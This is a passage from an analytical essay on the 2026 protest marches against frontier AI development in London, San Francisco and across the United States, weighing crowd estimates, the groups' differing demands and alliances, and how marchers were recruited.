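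Newport is persuasive about the break-ins, which happened while the companies were testing how well their models could hack. His reading of Hubinger is weaker, because Hubinger was writing about a future superintelligence, for which Anthropic had no alignment plan, not that summer's agents. The claim about revenue is also doubtful, since customers value an agent more the longer it can work unattended. Newport is closer to the protesters than his tone suggests. He wants companies to halt a line of development and welcomed a call to boycott their consumer products.

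Forlini complained instead that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon proposed no law, named no project to cancel and published no documents. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really a whistleblower, because he revealed no secret wrongdoing.

That description is accurate, but Coxon had said he had seen no wrongdoing of that kind. He objected to the race itself, which the companies conduct in public. Forlini also conceded that a warning without documents may make it easier for other employees to speak, since they would not have to prove a case. Coxon did not have to supply a remedy himself, because PauseAI had been campaigning for one for three years.

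The suspicion that the warnings were marketing is harder to settle. Critics told Axios that the companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on the blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) treated the San Francisco protests as part of a manufactured panic. Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt", and he had no Anthropic shares to profit from. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, so this defence is weaker for them. However, a company about to sell shares has to tell investors about its risks, and a senior employee who publicly admits to having no plan for the largest one seems unlikely to attract buyers. Axios replied to the critics that dozens of people inside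 the companies had sounded increasingly frightened for months, though it granted that outsiders could not verify such vague warnings.

Even a sincere warning can make the product look more impressive, as critics of the 2023 letters had argued. Evidence of sincerity therefore counters the charge of deceit but does not show that the publicity hurt Anthropic.

### Complaints from the people in charge

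Frickel and Gross expect a secure older scholar or a well-connected younger one to lead a revolt, and Coxon was neither. The high-status complainants, Hubinger, Pachocki and Amodei, gave the complaints their authority and kept their jobs, while Coxon, the most junior, resigned.

The grievance was also unusual because the people who held it were running the thing they complained about. Garfinkel could reject Parsons's theory and practise a different sociology, but Amodei thinks that if Anthropic stops, a less careful company will take the lead, so he asks governments to slow everyone down. Protesters outside Anthropic were demanding something close to what its chief executive had just endorsed. Trazzi's answer, from his earlier campaigning, was that a chief executive who says he expects to pause has not committed to anything.

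These insiders drew their credibility more from access to models the public has not seen than from scholarly reputation. That access makes them good witnesses to how the models behave and to what their colleagues say in private. It helps them less in estimating the probability of extinction, which nobody can observe, even from inside a company.

Agreement among Anthropic's staff is also weaker evidence than it looks. The company's founders left OpenAI and presented Anthropic as the more safety-minded company, which attracts people who are already worried. Hubinger had worked at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. His estimate for a single decade is more than double the 5 per cent that the median researcher gave, with no time limit, in AI Impacts' surveys of the wider field. However, those surveys came before the break-ins.

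## The marches of 2026 and the alliance with other critics of AI

The emergency protests after Coxon's posts drew on groups that had been marching since February. To seek public support, those groups could demand only an end to the race to build superintelligence, or they could join people who were angry about jobs, data centres, surveillance and the copying of artists' work. Organisers tried both approaches across six events between February and December 2026. Two of them, both in London, were called March Against the Machines but had different leaders and demands.

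### London, 28 February

PauseAI UK organised the first march with Pull the Plug, a new British group. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how Britain develops AI. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually picked by lot, hear evidence and vote on recommendations. Climate campaigners have long asked for such assemblies, with little success.

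The marchers walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. They wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they support a pause. PauseAI (2026) called this a first step towards binding international regulation and noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already backed a pause in principle. It also quoted Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction at between 10 and 50 per cent if companies build a superintelligence. AI Impacts' surveys found a median of 5 per cent, though their question was about advanced AI in general.

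The speakers had little in common. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI and attacked the power of large companies. Afterwards the marchers ate together and discussed their fears in small groups.

Estimates of the crowd run from 100 people to thousands. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a hostile account in *The Spectator*, put 100 activists at the warm-up rally. PauseAI said there were more than 300. Transformer reported an estimated 300 at the busiest point and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), one of the group's volunteers recalled marching with "thousands of other people".

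The first three accounts are compatible, because Evans described the crowd before the march set off and a total for the day is higher than a peak. But "thousands" is at least four times the total that one of the organisers gave, and organisers have no reason to undercount. Nobody published an independent head count, so about 300 marchers is the best estimate. That is still five times the size of the crowd outside Google DeepMind the previous June.

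### Stop the AI Race and the conditional pause

Three weeks later, on 21 March, the group Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, organised the march with others. One of the speakers described it in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. The marchers wanted company heads to admit that AI is moving too fast and to say that they would gladly stop if governments could get everyone to stop together. Going by the speaker's figures, roughly 150 people marched, but there is no independent count. The speaker also wrote that protests against data centres had probably been larger.

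By the next march, on 11 July, the group had reduced its demand to one sentence. It asked the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause the development of its most advanced models if every other major company in the world "credibly does the same". Thirteen groups took part. The writer Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, estimated the crowd in the low hundreds, which is consistent with the "hundreds" in press coverage, though again nobody published a count. He came because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it, and he would not have joined a march on the theme of "AI BAD".

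The companies usually defend themselves by saying that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. The condition answers that defence, because a company head who makes the promise doesn't have to stop until the others do. Sloan thought Anthropic had already come close to making this promise. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, had written that if there were ways to verify that other developers had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". Trazzi did not count such statements as commitments.

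The demand has two weaknesses. First, if two companies each promise to stop when the other stops, the race could continue without either breaking its promise. Somebody has to set a common date and check that everyone keeps to it, and only governments are likely to manage that. Second, the promise depends on every major company stopping, so one refusal in any country releases all the others.

Future Humanism, a small website, quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, as saying that he doesn't think "the pressure on companies will ever work", because the companies are built not to care. Yet his group's February march had made a demand of the heads of those companies. The demand would make sense if it was really aimed at politicians, who might find a pause easier to support once the companies had accepted it in principle.

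Trazzi also shifted his attention from companies towards governments. He began in 2025 outside one company's office, and in the spring and summer of 2026 he addressed the heads of all the companies. In September he turned to San Francisco's city government, and by October Stop the AI Race was a partner in a walkout organised by a group that wants Congress to act.

### Irreplaceable and the national walkout

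That group, Irreplaceable, was only two months old. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded it, and it launched in August. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner groups, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race.

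Irreplaceable sums up its aims as a say, a stake and a slowdown. The say is public control over how and where people use AI, the stake is an economy that benefits everyone, and the slowdown would prevent the development of AI systems that pose existential risks. Its *Our Plan* sets out a five-year timetable. The group wants to recruit members in 2026, bring labour, consumer, child safety and climate groups together in 2027, press candidates in the 2028 elections, and win federal legislation in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030.

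The walkout took place on Tuesday 20 October in 50 American cities and campuses, to demand a national freeze on AI development and more public say in how to regulate it. Two days earlier, organisers had told Boston 25 News that they expected students from seven universities outside the Massachusetts State House (*Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, 2026). News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at the State University of New York at Purchase and at Fordham University. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED.

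No national total is available. If each of the 50 sites drew between 25 and 100 people, between 1,250 and 5,000 took part. That would probably make the walkout the largest of the six events, though the crowd at each site would have been small. The day of the week may also have affected turnout. San Francisco's Saturday marches in March and July were several times larger than its Tuesday rally in October or its Thursday rally in September, where Torrez had also counted about two dozen people. Student walkouts have to take place on weekdays, when classes are held.

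Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the movement for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. It says Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink", but the two governments never adopted the freeze, and their treaty to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles came five years later. The campaigners of 1982 wanted both superpowers to stop at the same time, with each able to verify that the other had. Their demand was closer to Stop the AI Race's conditional pause than to a freeze in one country.

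### London, 21 November and 5 December

Supporters of the two approaches then went to Downing Street separately. On 21 November PauseAI led a march there from the BBC's headquarters. Anadolu Ajansı recorded one placard calling AI the stupidest way to die and another saying it was not too late to regulate. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI wanted a moratorium on advanced AI until verifiable safety measures and democratic controls were in place.

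Two weeks later Pull the Plug marched much the same route with giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. It gave this march the name that Extinction Rebellion's volunteer had used for the February one. Mills lists Extinction Rebellion as a joint organiser, while Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) credits Pull the Plug alone. Neither names PauseAI as an organiser. The separate marches don't prove that the groups had fallen out, since each may have wanted to set its own demands.

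| Date and place | Organisers | Main demand | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, London | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, with Assemble and Mad Youth Organise | Company heads should publicly support a pause | More than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the whole day (Pull the Plug); "thousands" (an Extinction Rebellion volunteer) |
| 21 March, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Company heads should say they want to stop | Roughly 150 (a speaker) |
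| 11 July, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race, with other groups | Company heads should promise to pause if all the others do | Low hundreds (a participant) |
| 20 October, 50 American cities and campuses | Irreplaceable and 22 partners | A national freeze on AI development | Dozens at the sites with reports; no national total |
| 21 November, London | PauseAI | A moratorium until AI is safe and under democratic control | Hundreds to around 1,000 (press) |
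| 5 December, London | Pull the Plug, with Extinction Rebellion | Regulation and public control of AI, and limits on data centres | Hundreds (press) |

PauseAI described the November march as its largest yet. Its London crowds had numbered about 300 less than nine months earlier, so they had doubled roughly every five months if 1,000 people came in November, or in about a year if 500 came. Without a reliable count, it is impossible to say whether growth had sped up or slowed since 2025, when PauseAI UK estimated a doubling every seven months. The February crowd also included Pull the Plug's supporters, who had their own march in December.

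### What each side left out

Sociologists call it frame bridging when a movement connects its account of a problem with another group's. Fournes did this in a speech in February. He listed the marchers' concerns as safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity, and told them, "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." He did not list extinction, though his colleagues raised it at other stops on the route.

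Lurken partly agreed with him. She told Transformer that there were good points on both sides, and that people could discuss the harms AI does now along with "less likely but very serious scenarios". Her wording was conciliatory, but most PauseAI organisers would not accept "less likely" as a description of extinction. Joseph Miller had just called it "the most important issue of our age".

An exchange on the February march shows how one protester chose which fears to talk about. A man in his thirties started walking beside the Extinction Rebellion volunteer and asked what she feared most about AI. She thought first of war and surveillance, but decided that these were hard to explain to a stranger mid-march, so she told him about data centres and the water they use. He turned out to be a lawyer who worried that AI sometimes wrote better than he did. Her account of the day covers nature, jobs,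 creativity and democratic control, but does not mention extinction by AI.

By December, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, damage to the environment, the theft of copyright work, and harm to women, racialised people and trans people, but not superintelligence. Supporters could sign up to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, and anyone worried about superintelligence had to tick "Other". Some marchers raised the worry anyway, and Mills saw placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us".

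Partners added their own concerns. Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) repeated much of Pull the Plug's list, added the "psycho-spiritual" effects of AI, and recommended an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV on protecting the human person. A long list lets more groups take part, but makes it harder for a minister to know what would satisfy them.

Irreplaceable kept the warnings about extinction but used them as evidence of how reckless AI executives are. The walkout's web page opened with warnings from insiders, including Hubinger's estimate and Coxon's accusation that the companies were gambling with people's lives, then moved straight on to stolen work, lost jobs, the climate and surveillance. Critics in AI ethics thought talk of extinction flattered the companies, but Irreplaceable's approach gives people someone to be angry with. It may therefore be the most effective way any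 of the organisers found to unite people worried about extinction with other critics of AI.

The alliance becomes harder to maintain when the partners discuss remedies. A pause on the most advanced models would not undo the copying of an illustrator's pictures, bring back a lost job, or stop existing chatbots from misleading people. Stricter copyright and privacy law would not prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. The two sides' interests overlap most over data centres, which companies need to train larger models. A farmer who blocks one to protect the water supply also slows the development of more advanced AI a little.

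They also differ over who should decide. PauseAI wants AI to be both safe and under democratic control. Pull the Plug would leave the decision to citizens' assemblies, which might vote to continue developing AI after hearing the evidence. After its December march, Pull the Plug planned a public meeting on the results of what it called Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI, according to its website.

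Timing may divide them even more. Irreplaceable's plan would put binding rules in place by 2030. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer interviewed for Huck magazine's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, expects that it could happen within two years. For anyone who accepts such dates, the rules would probably come too late, while a nurse worried about her job would consider four years quick for a federal law.

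Some people who came for the original cause felt uneasy. One participant in the February march wrote on a forum, in *thoughts on the pause ai protest*, that it had mostly been about billionaires and technology companies, whatever its stated purpose. The writer didn't feel that the other group was cooperating, and would regret having added to the numbers if reporters described the march that way. Leicht had predicted this kind of drift. Sloan, who wasn't convinced that the danger was existential, shared the unease and preferred a march with one demand.

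The broad approach also attracts people who would not march over the risk of extinction alone. Transformer found that the February marchers it interviewed talked most about the environment, and that none had followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had filled the technology news. Three picture-book authors and illustrators were protesting against the copying of their work. A musician wanted the government to license useful applications of AI and ban the rest. One man with a master's degree in computational intelligence, though, said he feared Bostrom's paperclip scenario.

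### Who brought the marchers

The San Francisco speaker's essay is a useful test of Frickel and Gross's third proposition, on sustained contact with possible recruits, because the speaker had expected publicity to work and seems to have been disappointed. Volunteers had handed out flyers and promoted the march widely, yet "virtually everyone" seemed to be there because they knew someone else who was going. The speaker compared this to an unknown band, which at first plays to its friends and their friends. Most of the marchers already believed that AI was likely to kill everyone.

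Organisers deliberately used these friendships. *you should come to the ai protest*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a Saturday march in San Francisco, promised that "all of your coolest friends will be there". It also said the march would be legal and have a police escort, and discussed doubts the writer had once shared. Klandermans's research suggests that this is a sensible approach.

The essay's evidence comes only from people who marched. In the Bay Area's AI safety community, almost everyone knows somebody who might march, so the people who stayed home may have had just as many friends in the crowd. McAdam could show that friendship mattered in Freedom Summer because he compared volunteers who went with those who withdrew. Nobody has made that comparison for the marches against AI. A speaker is also more likely to meet well-connected marchers than people who came alone and left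 early.

The December march supports the proposition in another way. Thirty-five people came by coach from north Devon, where they are fighting a plan by the company XLinks for a data centre and battery store near Great Torrington. Hundreds had already attended public meetings there, according to Socialist Worker. One of the marchers, a farmer and local councillor, feared for the water supply after a severe drought, though the company says its cooling system would not drain it. Another group came from the campaign against a data centre on the site of the old Truman Brewery in east London. These campaigners had already spent months organising together, so Pull the Plug only had to persuade them to travel, which its pay-what-you-can buses made easier.

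Both approaches relied on personal contact but reached different networks. Stop the AI Race drew on friendships among people who already feared superintelligence, and those run out fairly quickly. Pull the Plug could draw on whole organisations and their members, although those members came for their own reasons. The July march, with thirteen groups, fell somewhere in between and was probably larger than the one in March.

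Contact doesn't explain everyone's involvement. Sloan had been thinking about AI for ten years and says he marched because the demand was clear. Rehman studied astrophysics at Leicester and, after losing her religious faith, had taken up biology in the hope of extending human life. She became convinced of the danger as she learned more about AI, put her degree on hold, and helped to organise the emergency protest after Coxon resigned. Her story fits the rival explanation at least as well, though Huck does not report whom she met along the way.

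PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups in September offers a rough test of how far news can replace friends in getting people to protest. Tens of thousands signed up, and ten weeks later at most about 1,000 people marched with PauseAI in London. Even if there were only 20,000 sign-ups and every marcher was among them, 19 out of 20 would have stayed at home. About the same share of sympathisers with the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles stayed at home, but they had only told a pollster that they agreed with it.
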